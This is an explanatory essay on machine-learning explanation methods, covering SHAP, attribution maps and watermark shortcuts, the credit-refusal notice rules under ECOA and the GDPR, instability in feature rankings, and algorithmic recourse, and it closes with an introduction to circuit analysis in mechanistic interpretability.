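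Many scientists also use SHAP to decide which features to discard. They average the size of a feature's scores over a whole dataset and discard the feature if the average is small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that discarding the feature can be a mistake even if its score is zero for every real record.

A feature can have a SHAP score of zero even when changing it would change the model's output. In the warehouse, half the items are orange with black seams and the rest have neither feature. Suppose a model outputs 1 for items with both features, 0 for items with neither, 2 for seams alone and 1 for orange alone. The SHAP score for colour is zero on every recorded item, because its effects with and without seams cancel out. But painting a plain item orange, or removing the orange from a basketball,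 would raise the output by 1.

To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the scores. In the warehouse, this makes all four combinations of colour and seams equally common, and colour's score becomes ¼ or −¼ on every item. The researchers prove that if a feature's average score on data shuffled this way is small, removing the feature will have little effect on the predictions. This result is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which concerns one case and its surroundings, because it uses scores from many artificial cases to answer a question about the whole model.

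### Watermarks in trained image models

Image models provide the most direct test of the auditor's problem. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) to examine a classifier that recognised horses. LRP traces a network's output back through its layers to the pixels. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared in about a fifth of the horse images, and this became a standard example of what attribution can do.

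Earlier researchers had run sanity checks in which they replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that some saliency maps, a kind of heat map, stayed almost the same. Because these maps depend so little on what the network learned, they may show little more than the edges in the picture.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) repeated the watermark story with a comparison the original lacked. They trained networks on 9,600 photographs to tell cats from dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so a network could use it as a clue. In a second version, half the dogs and half the cats had it, so it was useless as a clue. In a third, no image had it.

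Networks trained on images where the watermark helped distinguish cats from dogs learned to rely on it. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar test images but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on images where it was equally common on both had an AUC of about 0.89 on every test set.

The attribution maps mostly failed to reflect this difference. Clark and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients, a version of SHAP and three other methods, and measured how much importance each gave to the watermarked area compared with the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while the watermark's usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3%. The maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained on images without watermarks, and looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection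 filter.

Some of that highlighting may have been accurate. The AUC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on the test set where most dog images had a watermark, so the unfamiliar mark was affecting their outputs too. But if a map highlights the watermark whether or not the network learned a shortcut, an auditor can't use the map as evidence of one, even when it correctly shows that those pixels influence the output.

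Other experiments have gone better. When the classifier in the textbook's car and cat example had learned the shortcut, a simple saliency map peaked in the marked corner for 96% of the marked images, and a method called Grad-CAM did so for all of them. The peaks rarely fell there for the classifier that hadn't learned it. But the square was on every car and no cats, which made it a much stronger clue than Clark and colleagues' watermark. Also, neither method is complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

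*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) varies the strength of the shortcut by training classifiers to distinguish horses from zebras with a watermark on different proportions of the training images. It then ranks 12 parts of the image by their average importance on an LRP map, where 1 is the most important. With the watermark on 25% of the images, its average rank was about 2.3, although adding or removing it changed accuracy by only 3.6%. At higher proportions, the rank improved only to about 1.5, while the change in accuracy grew to 50%. The maps revealed the shortcut even when it had little effect on accuracy, but they were a poor measure of how much it mattered. An auditor might have detected it just as early by comparing the classifier's numerical output for each image with and without the watermark, which is more sensitive than counting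 wrong answers.

That comparison is possible only if the auditor already suspects the watermark. An X-ray might contain many other things that a program could use, and nobody can list them all in advance. Attribution maps are more useful for suggesting what to test than for drawing conclusions, because a false lead takes only a few extra runs to rule out. For example, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups maps with similar spatial patterns to find candidate regions, then alters those regions in test images to see whether the model's performance changes. The grouping matters because averaging all the maps can hide a shortcut that appears in different places or in only some of the images.

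Altering an image convincingly is harder than changing a number in a table. If an auditor blacks out a watermark, the program may respond to the black patch rather than to the watermark's absence. *RoentMod* describes a generative model that edits chest X-rays realistically, so that researchers can change one finding and see whether another program's diagnosis changes when it shouldn't. The generative model may also alter something else in the image, which could make the test misleading.

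## A refused applicant who must be told the main reasons

Applicants refused credit by an American lender are entitled to know why under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it. The rule's text, as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, requires the lender's statement to be specific and to indicate the principal reasons for the refusal. Telling applicants that they fell short of a qualifying score is not enough.

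### What the notice has to contain

*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) official commentary on the regulation, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must name a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB sets no number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The notice needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

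In a 2023 circular reprinted by Compliance Alliance, the CFPB said these notices are meant to promote fairness and equal opportunity, partly by helping to prevent discrimination. Specific reasons also help applicants notice mistakes in their files. Both purposes require the notice to state the lender's actual reasons. An invented reason could hide discrimination and would send the applicant to check the wrong record.

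Some lenders use models too complex for them to accurately identify why they refused an applicant. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that these lenders still had to give the main reasons. A 2023 circular, also printed in the Federal Register (2024), covered AI models and the checklists on sample forms. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), though WBK reports that it might later reissue some of the withdrawn items.

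The withdrawal left the regulation in place. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns these notices, and the commentary still requires lenders to give the factors actually scored. Lenders with complex models therefore have the same duty as before and less official advice on how to meet it. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), Colorado will also require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan, starting on 1 January 2027.

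### From reasons to a ranking

A lender that scores 20 factors and reports four needs a way to rank them. For credit scores, the commentary accepts two methods, along with any other that gives substantially similar results. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and reports the largest shortfalls. The average can be that of applicants who only just passed or of all applicants.

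The two methods can disagree. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 15 for debt-to-income ratio. Applicants who only just passed average 30 and 28, so the applicant's larger shortfall is in the debt ratio (13 points, against 10 for income). All applicants together average 42 and 30, which makes income the larger shortfall (22 points, against 15 for the debt ratio). Two lenders with the same scorecard could therefore refuse the same person, put different reasons first and both comply. This happens because the word "principal" doesn't pick out a single ranking, not because the scorecard is hard to read.

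More complicated models don't award points for each factor, so a lender might rank factors by attribution scores such as SHAP's instead. There are three properties one could reasonably want from such a ranking:

- It is *faithful* if it never puts one feature above another that the model's scores place higher.
- It is *stable* if it stays the same when the lender retrains the model.
- It is *complete* if it puts every pair of features in order. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP scores.)

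"Faithful" also has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, because it describes only how well a ranking matches the attribution scores. A ranking can match the SHAP scores perfectly and still mislead someone about what would change the model's output.

### Many models that fit equally well

Many different models often fit the same data with about the same accuracy. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The warehouse is a simple case, since a model that sorted by colour and one that sorted by seams each fitted every record.

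Lenders can run into the effect just by retraining a model. Many use gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio carry nearly the same information. The first tree splits on whichever predicts slightly better in its random sample of the records. Later trees then gain less from splitting on the other feature, because the first tree has already used the information the two share. A different random seed, the number that determines the samples, may lead the first tree to split on the other feature instead.

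Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads estimate the size of this advantage in *The Attribution Impossibility*. In an idealised calculation, the favoured feature's score is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is the correlation between the two features. At a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is about 5.3. In simulations, it was about 2 for trees with a single split and about 1.3 for trees three levels deep.

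The effect is more extreme in a lasso model, a linear model that drops redundant inputs. The model tends to keep one of the two features and give the other a weight of exactly zero. A person could read every weight in it, so transparency doesn't prevent the effect either.

### Why the three properties conflict

The proof starts with two models that training could produce, one that scores income above debt ratio and one that scores debt ratio above income. A complete ranking has to put one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both models. If income comes first, the ranking isn't faithful to the second model, and if debt ratio comes first, it isn't faithful to the first.

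The three properties conflict, since a lender can have any two of them but not all three. Ranking the features by one model's scores is faithful and complete. Ranking them alphabetically is stable and complete, but useless. Calling the two features tied is stable and contradicts neither model, but it leaves the pair unranked.

Caraker and colleagues' formal definition of faithfulness is stricter than the one used here. It requires the ranking to reproduce every difference in the model's scores, so a tie also counts as unfaithful, and faithfulness and stability conflict even if completeness isn't required. The choice they advertise among faithfulness, stability and completeness makes sense only under the weaker definition.

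They also checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. The central theorem assumes only that the two opposed models exist. The other results among the 305 checked statements use up to 16 further assumptions. One is that a feature's score is proportional to how often the trees split on it. On real data, the ratio of score to splits varied by about 35% of its average for trees with a single split and 66% for deeper ones, so the formula for the head start is only a rough guide. Translating the work into Lean also exposed two contradictions in the original assumptions.

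Lean can't establish whether a particular lender's training produces models that rank features differently, so someone has to train several models and compare their rankings. Correlation between features is not enough to rule out a ranking with all three properties, although the paper's subtitle says that no ranking can have them "under collinearity", meaning whenever features are correlated. If one of two correlated features matters much more than the other, every model that training produces may rank them the same way.

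### How often rankings flip

In the paper's main example, a lender trains a credit model 20 times with different seeds. Income is the top factor in about half of the models, and debt-to-income ratio is the top factor in the rest. This is a flip rate of about 50%, the maximum, which means the order of the two features is random. The same applicant could receive a notice citing insufficient income or one citing excessive debt, depending on the seed.

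The example is an illustration, and instability was mostly lower in the same paper's credit tests. In artificial data where income and debt ratio had a correlation of 0.99, their ranking flipped 8% of the time. In 32,581 real loans from LendingClub, no correlated pair was unstable. For instance, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much, so it always ranked higher.

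A simulation of refusal notices used 25 models and 10,000 applications, with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on which model the lender used. The most common swap was between salary and bonus. A lender could avoid many of these swaps by giving "income" as the reason, which would probably be just as informative to the applicant.

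The highest flip rates came from medical data. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance, and their order flipped 48% of the time. Of the dataset's 435 pairs of features, 162 flipped more than 10% of the time. The number fell to 102 when every model used the same training and test records, so over a third of the unstable pairs depended on changes in the records as well as the seed.

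To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. By this standard, 52 of the 77 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

They call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true rate is close to 10%. But a pair with a true rate of only 5% also has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the threshold by luck. If a dataset had 30 such pairs, all independent, the chance that at least one would exceed it is about 90%. Datasets with more features have more pairs, which may account for part of the steep rise with size.

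One unstable pair of features also needn't affect a refusal notice. In a set of German credit records, the unstable pair was the applicant's type of job and whether they had a telephone. Neither was among the four most important features, which included the state of their current account and the length of the loan. The survey shows that unstable rankings are common in benchmark data, but not that 68% of lenders would give unstable reasons.

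### Averaging many models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose a method called DASH. It trains at least 25 models with different seeds, averages each feature's SHAP scores across them, and reports a tie where the averages are too close to separate. It does not change the lender's own model or its predictions.

Averaging helps because the random advantages partly cancel. If the gap between two features' scores has a true average of Δ and varies between models with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of its average over *M* models is σ/√*M*. Limiting the chance of putting the features in the wrong order to 5% takes about

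*M* = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

models. When Δ is a third of σ, that comes to 25.

Averaging doesn't settle the order of two features that matter equally. The gap between their averages shrinks as the lender trains more models, but either feature is still equally likely to come out ahead. The stability comes from the rule for declaring a tie. The paper suggests calling two features tied if the average gap is less than 1.96 times its standard error. Under this rule, equal features will still be ranked as different about one time in twenty.

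In one simulation, averaging 25 models cut the flip rate from 48% to below 1%. In another, with a different set-up but the same correlation, it fell from 18.7% to 3.7%. The order of the two breast cancer measurements still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 models, and by the formula that pair needs about 120. The reported rate drops to zero with 50 models, but the experiment had trained only 50, so there was no second average to compare with the first.

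A lender could also drop one feature from each correlated pair. That removes the conflict, but it changes the model and may discard useful information.

### Whether a refusal notice needs to be stable

The worked example in *The Attribution Impossibility* treats the changing notice as a compliance risk and recommends naming income and debt ratio jointly, based on the average. This seems to misread the duty. The commentary calls for the factors the lender actually scored, and the lender scored the applicant with one model. The other 24 models had no part in the decision. If retraining had produced a model that relied on something else, that model would have scored the applicant, and a different reason could have been correct.

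The average can even make a notice false. Suppose the lender uses a lasso model that kept income and gave debt ratio a weight of zero, while about half of the retrained models did the opposite. The average would show the two factors as equally important, and the notice would cite debt ratio, which had no effect on the refusal. Under the commentary, the reasons from a scoring system must relate only to factors the system scored.

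Caraker and colleagues accept much of this elsewhere in the paper. They note that a fixed model gives a reproducible ranking, and they recommend reporting the single model's scores, with a warning, when someone needs an explanation of that model, as a refused applicant does.

The order of the reasons also matters less than the theorem might suggest, because the commentary doesn't require a lender to list the principal reasons in order of importance. If income and debt ratio are both among the four, the applicant sees both, whichever ranks higher. A flip in the ranking changes which reasons the applicant sees only when it moves a factor into or out of the four.

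A lender that still wants stable reasons could score each applicant with all 25 models and base its decision on the average output. SHAP scores are linear, so the average of a feature's 25 signed scores is exactly its score for the combined model. The reasons would then be faithful to the model that refused the applicant, and they would usually change less when the lender trained a new set of models. But this would also change some decisions, and the lender would have to run 25 models for every application.

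The lender can mostly avoid the conflict in the notice by giving up stability. Faithfulness is harder to replace, and a lender that ranks factors by their SHAP scores still has to show that the scores identify what counted against the applicant.

### Purposes that do need stability

An auditor may have to approve a training procedure that a bank will run every month. A feature ranking from January's model is poor evidence about February's model, so the auditor should compare several retrained models and treat as a group any features whose order keeps changing. The paper, dated May 2026, recommends averaged rankings for such reports but cites guidance that regulators had replaced in April. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and two other agencies issued the new guidance, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic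 AI, as American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out.

Fairness reviews need stability for some questions and not others. Postal code can stand in for race and often correlates with income. In an example from Caraker and colleagues, a review finds that postal code is a model's third most important feature, but after retraining it drops to eighth. They conclude that the finding depends on the seed and not on the model's reliance on postal code. But the two models may rely on it to different degrees, in which case both findings are right. A reviewer who wants to know whether the current model discriminates should examine that model, for instance by changing the postal code and comparing outputs. The reviewer needs several models to judge whether the bank's method tends to produce discriminatory ones.

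Federal law now gives lenders less reason to investigate this. Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be illegal because it disadvantages a protected group, whatever the lender intended. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations are challenging the amended rule in court. However, the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026).

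Scientific claims have the strongest need for stability. A researcher who publishes a ranking of tumour measurements usually means to make a claim about tumours, and a ranking that reverses with a new seed can't support one. Caraker and colleagues list four pairs of measurements from the breast cancer data that published studies had ranked as if their order were settled. The pairs' flip rates ranged from 28% to 48%. Reporting a tie would be better, since the data don't show which measurement in each pair matters more. Even a stable ranking may not identify causes, because 25 models trained on the pneumonia records could all predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

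## A refused applicant who wants to know what to change

An American refusal notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without indicating how long would have been enough. An applicant who plans to reapply needs to know what to change and by how much. European law comes closer to requiring this information, although its main aim is to help people challenge decisions.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

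The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Lawyers long disagreed about whether the regulation entitles people to an explanation of a particular decision. Article 22 requires companies to let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, but only the preamble mentions an explanation. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but a general description of the system might have satisfied that.

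The Court of Justice of the European Union resolved the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

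The agency itself hadn't refused the applicant. But in an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

In CK's case, the Court found that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result, mainly so that they can express a view on the decision and contest it. A company can't refuse to explain on the grounds that its system is complicated. If it claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

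An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, CK's value for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores so that CK could check the calculation. The Court of Justice ruled that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the agency might satisfy the law by telling CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

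The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* describes how the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers certain high-risk systems, and Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness are high-risk. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right could apply when a loan officer refuses someone partly because of a model's score. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

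According to Holistic AI's *Recital 171*, the stated purpose of Article 86 is to help people exercise their rights. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) argues for explanations that help people spot breaches of the law and complain to a regulator. Neither text is about helping a refused applicant get accepted next time.

Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, the general date given in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk. It also exempts systems put on the market before 2 December 2027 until their design changes significantly. A refused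 borrower will therefore probably struggle to use Article 86 before that date, and perhaps for longer if the lender keeps an old system.

The GDPR right is available now, though it may change too. In August 2026, *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) reported that the European Parliament was still considering a separate proposal to amend the GDPR.

### Contesting a decision and changing its outcome

To contest a refusal, an applicant needs to know what the lender relied on, including things she can't change. Suppose a model counted a debt she had already repaid and marked her down for her age. Both give her grounds to object, even though she has nothing left to pay on the debt and can't change her age.

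An applicant who wants a different outcome needs recourse, a change she could make to her own inputs that would improve the model's decision. An explanation that offers recourse can leave out her age, which she cannot change. The change it recommends must be within her power and must lead to a better decision.

A counterfactual explanation describes a set of inputs that would have led to a better decision, usually the set closest to the person's own. The Court suggested this kind of explanation in CK's case. Whether a counterfactual helps someone contest a decision or obtain recourse depends on which one the lender chooses. Telling applicants that they would have been accepted if they were 35 may expose unlawful discrimination, but they can't act on it. If the lender instead tells them that they would have been accepted with €200 more income a month, they learn what to change but not that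 their age played a role.

Sometimes a person can't change one input without changing another. Paying off a debt may use up savings that also count towards the score, so advice to reduce the debt and keep the savings may be impossible to follow. Researchers therefore also study recommending actions, such as repaying a loan, and use a causal model to work out how each action would affect all the inputs.

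### When advice counts as recourse

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that scores from complete and linear attribution methods can fail to show which way to change an input. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove a different result in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, which covers every method that gives each person a single set of scores.

They treat those scores as an arrow, φ(x), that starts at the person's current inputs, x. A positive score for income means "raise your income", and a negative one means "lower it". A counterfactual explanation also gives an arrow, which runs from the person's inputs to the recommended ones.

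To decide whether an arrow is good advice, they define two sets:

- A(x) contains every point the person can reach. These points lie within a distance δ of x and respect any other constraints, such as that age can't fall or that the person can change only two inputs.
- T(x) contains the points in A(x) that would satisfy the person, for example because the model's score there is high enough for a loan.

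A method is *recourse sensitive* if, for every x where T(x) isn't empty,

φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some y in T(x).

If a person has a way to succeed within reach, the arrow must point towards one. This requirement is lenient because any successful direction will do and the arrow's length doesn't matter, so the person may still have to find out how far to go. If nothing within reach would work, the arrow can point anywhere. Counterfactual explanations that recommend the nearest successful point always meet the requirement.

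The other property is robustness, which here means that the arrow varies continuously with the inputs, so a tiny difference between two people can't cause a jump in the advice they get. Robustness is also possible on its own. Giving everyone the same arrow would be robust but useless. A more serious example is SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slope over many slightly altered copies of the input.

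The theorem is that for any reach δ, and any goal that depends only on the model's old and new scores, there is a continuous model for which no method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. The remaining conditions are mild: some change of score must achieve the goal, leaving the score unchanged must not always achieve it, and the possible inputs must include a line longer than δ along which people can move.

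This is a conflict between properties. A method can know everything about the model and still be unable to combine the two.

### Two ways to fix a photograph

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a program that checks passport-style photographs, an example based on van Erven's frustrating attempts to get a new transport card for the Dutch railways. The program rejects a picture if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. Its score is the square of the difference in brightness, so it doesn't matter which of the two is lighter.

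Let x be the brightness of the person minus the brightness of the background, in units where the program accepts a picture if x² is at least 1. Suppose someone can change x by at most 1.1, perhaps by moving a lamp or finding a different wall.

| Current x | Change needed to reach 1 | Change needed to reach −1 | Advice that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | Up |
| 0.05 | +0.95 | −1.05 | Up or down |
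| −0.05 | +1.05 | −0.95 | Up or down |
| −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | Down |

The arrow has to be positive at 0.5, because reaching −1 would take a change of 1.5, and negative at −0.5 for the same reason. If the arrow varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between. A zero arrow means leaving the picture alone, but the program rejects every picture between −0.5 and 0.5. The advice therefore fails at least one person in that range, even though everyone there could fix their picture. If the advice is correct everywhere else, that person must be between −0.1 and 0.1, where a change in either direction would work.

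The conflict would disappear if people could change their pictures less. With a maximum change of 0.9, nobody between −0.1 and 0.1 could reach 1 or −1. The arrow could then pass through zero in that range without failing anyone who had recourse.

The proof for other goals replaces the x² curve with a flat-bottomed valley. Its width depends on how far people can move, so people near the left side can escape only to the left, those near the right side only to the right, and those in the middle either way. For models with more than one input, the proof lays the valley along a line through the space of possible inputs.

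Existing methods fail on this example in different ways. SmoothGrad gives an arrow of 2x, which points the right way everywhere except at 0, where it is zero. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives x², which is positive on both sides of 0. At −0.5 it therefore points up, although only going down would work.

Fokkema and colleagues also tried several methods on pictures of a simple user icon. For one rejected picture, the gradient-based methods and one version of LIME correctly indicated that the person and the background needed more contrast. For another rejected picture, every method gave all the pixels the same score, which suggests only lightening or darkening the whole picture evenly. That doesn't change the contrast, so none of the methods offered recourse, although a darker background would have worked.

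The researchers expect the same problem in most non-trivial models, including decision trees, neural networks and linear models with one squared input added. For a model with a single input, they show that continuous advice is possible exactly when everyone with recourse can be given a direction that works, and there is a gap between those who should raise the input and those who should lower it. This test leaves aside people who already have what they want. The photo checker fails it because people with recourse fill the whole range from −0.5 to 0.5, leaving no gap. The result extends to models with many inputs if each person can change only one of them.

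### Ways round the conflict

One solution is to offer more than one option. The photo program could tell someone at 0.2 that the picture needs to move up by 0.8 or down by 1.2. Both numbers vary smoothly from person to person, and people can judge for themselves whether 1.2 is too much. If the program hid changes larger than 1.1, the downward option would suddenly disappear as x rose past 0.1, but two people on either side of that point would still both get the upward option, which works for each of them.

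Fokkema and colleagues suggest sets of options too, and define continuity for sets. Offering a set is harder when there are many inputs, because infinitely many directions of change may lead to approval. A lender that shows an applicant three of them has to choose which three, and a small change in the applicant's data can abruptly change that choice.

It may also help to describe the change in different terms. The advice "increase the contrast between yourself and the background" works for every rejected picture, because the program's score always rises with contrast. This is a better explanation than a map of pixel scores, but it requires finding a simple quantity that the model responds to and that people know how to change.

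A lender could also give up continuity and recommend the nearest successful change. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority when the two conflict. That is surely right if the purpose is to get a better decision. In the photo example, the nearest change is an increase for anyone above 0 and a decrease for anyone below it, so the advice jumps only at 0. More generally, when everyone wants the same favourable classification and faces no other constraints, the points with two or more equally near successful changes take up no volume in the space of inputs. But the advice can differ sharply between people on either side of such a point, and in extreme cases everyone could be close to one.

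The most restrictive solution is to change the model so that the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that every point on a straight line between two accepted points is also accepted. Each person then has exactly one nearest accepted point, and advice to move there is both recourse sensitive and continuous. A linear score with a fixed pass mark always produces a convex region. The photo program doesn't, because it accepts −1 and 1 but not 0.

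Even when higher values are always better, advice that changes gradually with applicants' circumstances can fail. Suppose a lender accepts anyone who reaches 1 on either income or savings, in suitable units, and applicants can move a straight-line distance of up to 0.5. An applicant with 0.8 for income and 0.4 for savings can reach the income target but not the savings target. An applicant with 0.4 for income and 0.8 for savings can reach only the savings target. Someone with 0.6 for each can reach either, but dividing the effort equally would raise both only to about 0.95. If advice turns gradually from income to savings between the first applicant and the second, it will leave someone in between short of both targets.

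If the lender required both income and savings to reach 1, the accepted region would be convex and the problem would go away. But the lender would then refuse many people it now accepts. It would make little sense to refuse them just so that explanations could vary smoothly.

### Whether similar people need similar advice

The usual argument for robustness is that similar people should have similar options. A method that recommends the nearest change gives opposite advice to two people at 0.01 and −0.01, even though their pictures are nearly identical. Neither has much reason to complain, since both pieces of advice work and each requires a change of 0.99.

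If applicants face no other constraints and the lender measures everyone's effort in the same way, the distance to the nearest accepted point can't differ between two applicants by more than the distance between them, because either could move to the other's position and continue from there. A small difference between applicants may change the direction of the advice abruptly, but it changes the effort required only slightly. If fairness means asking similar people for similar effort, advice to make the nearest change already meets that standard.

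Errors in the data are a better reason to worry about jumps. Suppose the true value of x is 0.15, but the program measures it as −0.05 and recommends lowering it by 0.95. The person ends up at −0.8 and is rejected again. Reaching −1 would take a total change of 1.15, which is too far. If the program had also suggested raising x by 1.05, the person could have reached 1.2 and succeeded despite the error. A lender with unreliable records therefore has a practical reason to show more than one option, or to check the records before recommending a difficult change.

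### When the lender updates its model

Following advice can take months, and by then the lender may have a new model. Even routine retraining can change which factors matter most, as the experiments on American refusal notices showed. The smallest change that would win approval is especially fragile because it takes the applicant exactly to the pass mark, so any unfavourable shift in the model would mean another refusal.

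The lender could recommend a larger change than the current model requires, in case the model is updated. Suppose a model adds half of an applicant's income to half of their savings and requires a total of 1. Someone with 0.8 for each has to add 0.4 in total. If the next update could lower each weight from 0.5 to 0.45, the same person would need to add about 0.62, or 55% more, to be sure of acceptance. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) cites several methods that make recourse robust to limited changes in the model, including one that explicitly addresses the trade-off between robustness and the effort required of the applicant. It would be simpler for the lender to honour its advice for a fixed period, even if the model changes.

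Recourse can also fail because applicants follow it. Suppose that 90% of borrowers with a savings account repay their loans, compared with 60% of those without one. A lender that requires an 80% chance of repayment refuses people without an account and advises them to open one. If opening an account doesn't affect whether they repay, still only 60% of those who follow the advice will repay.

Suppose the lender has records for 1,000 borrowers who already had accounts, and 1,000 more people follow the advice, open accounts and get loans. When the lender retrains its model on all 2,000, the repayment rate for people with accounts is only 75%, so the new model refuses both groups.

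*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) calls recourse *performatively valid* if the updated model still accepts everyone for whom the recourse worked under the original model. This must hold however much of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice. The advice in the savings example isn't performatively valid, because it fails if 1,000 people follow it. It would still work if only 250 did, since the repayment rate would be 84%.

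Performative validity is a weaker requirement than the original model remaining the best fit to the new data. For example, a drop from 90% to 84% would make the old estimate wrong without changing anyone's decision.

### Getting the loan and being able to repay it

If opening an account had made people as reliable as existing account holders, the repayment rate would have stayed at 90% and the advice would still have been right after the update. The lender can't learn from its model whether opening an account changes borrowers in this way. Savings might help people through a bad month, or careful people might be more likely to save. The lender could have the same records, and so the same model, in either case, just as the pneumonia records fitted two different explanations involving intensive care.

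Another limit of supervised learning is that it cannot show which possibility is true when the records fit both. To find out whether an account makes people more likely to repay, the lender could offer a randomly chosen group of applicants help opening one and compare their later repayments with those of similar applicants who received no offer. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* also cites work on improvement-focused recourse, which aims to improve both the model's prediction and the actual outcome.

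But a refused applicant may not need to improve. In the savings example, 60% of the people without an account would have repaid their loans, and the lender refused them because it couldn't tell them apart from the rest. For them, opening an account is a cheap way to get a loan they can afford. For the other 40%, opening one leads to a loan they won't repay, which may leave them worse off than the refusal did.

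## Looking for the one circuit behind a behaviour

A lender's records can't show whether opening a savings account makes people more likely to repay, because nobody recorded the data that would settle the question. A researcher who asks how a neural network computes an answer seems much better placed, because they can read every weight, record every intermediate number and rerun the network as often as they like. One might therefore expect their question to have a single right answer.

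Mechanistic interpretability looks for such answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes it as the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour, which could help people understand networks better and control them more reliably. The typical result is a circuit, a part of the network that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers often write about "the circuit" for a task, as if each task had only one.

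### How researchers find and test a circuit

A language model consists mainly of attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Each component reads from a shared running total and adds its output back, so it can influence any later component. A circuit is a small set of these components and the connections between them.

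*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment, activation patching, as three runs of the model. Suppose a model completes "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave the keys to" with "Anna". In the first run, the researcher records the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on this sentence. The second run uses an altered sentence that no longer points to Anna, perhaps one in which Carl gives the keys. In the third, the researcher swaps one component's activations from one sentence into the other and checks how the output changes. The component is necessary if its activation from the altered sentence spoils the original answer, and sufficient if its activation from the original sentence restores that answer in the altered one.

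Automated methods do this on a large scale. One, ACDC, starts with the whole network and repeatedly removes the connections that affect the output least. To test the circuit that remains, researchers switch off everything else, or freeze it at some neutral value, and check whether the circuit still gives the model's answers. Then they try to work out what each part does.

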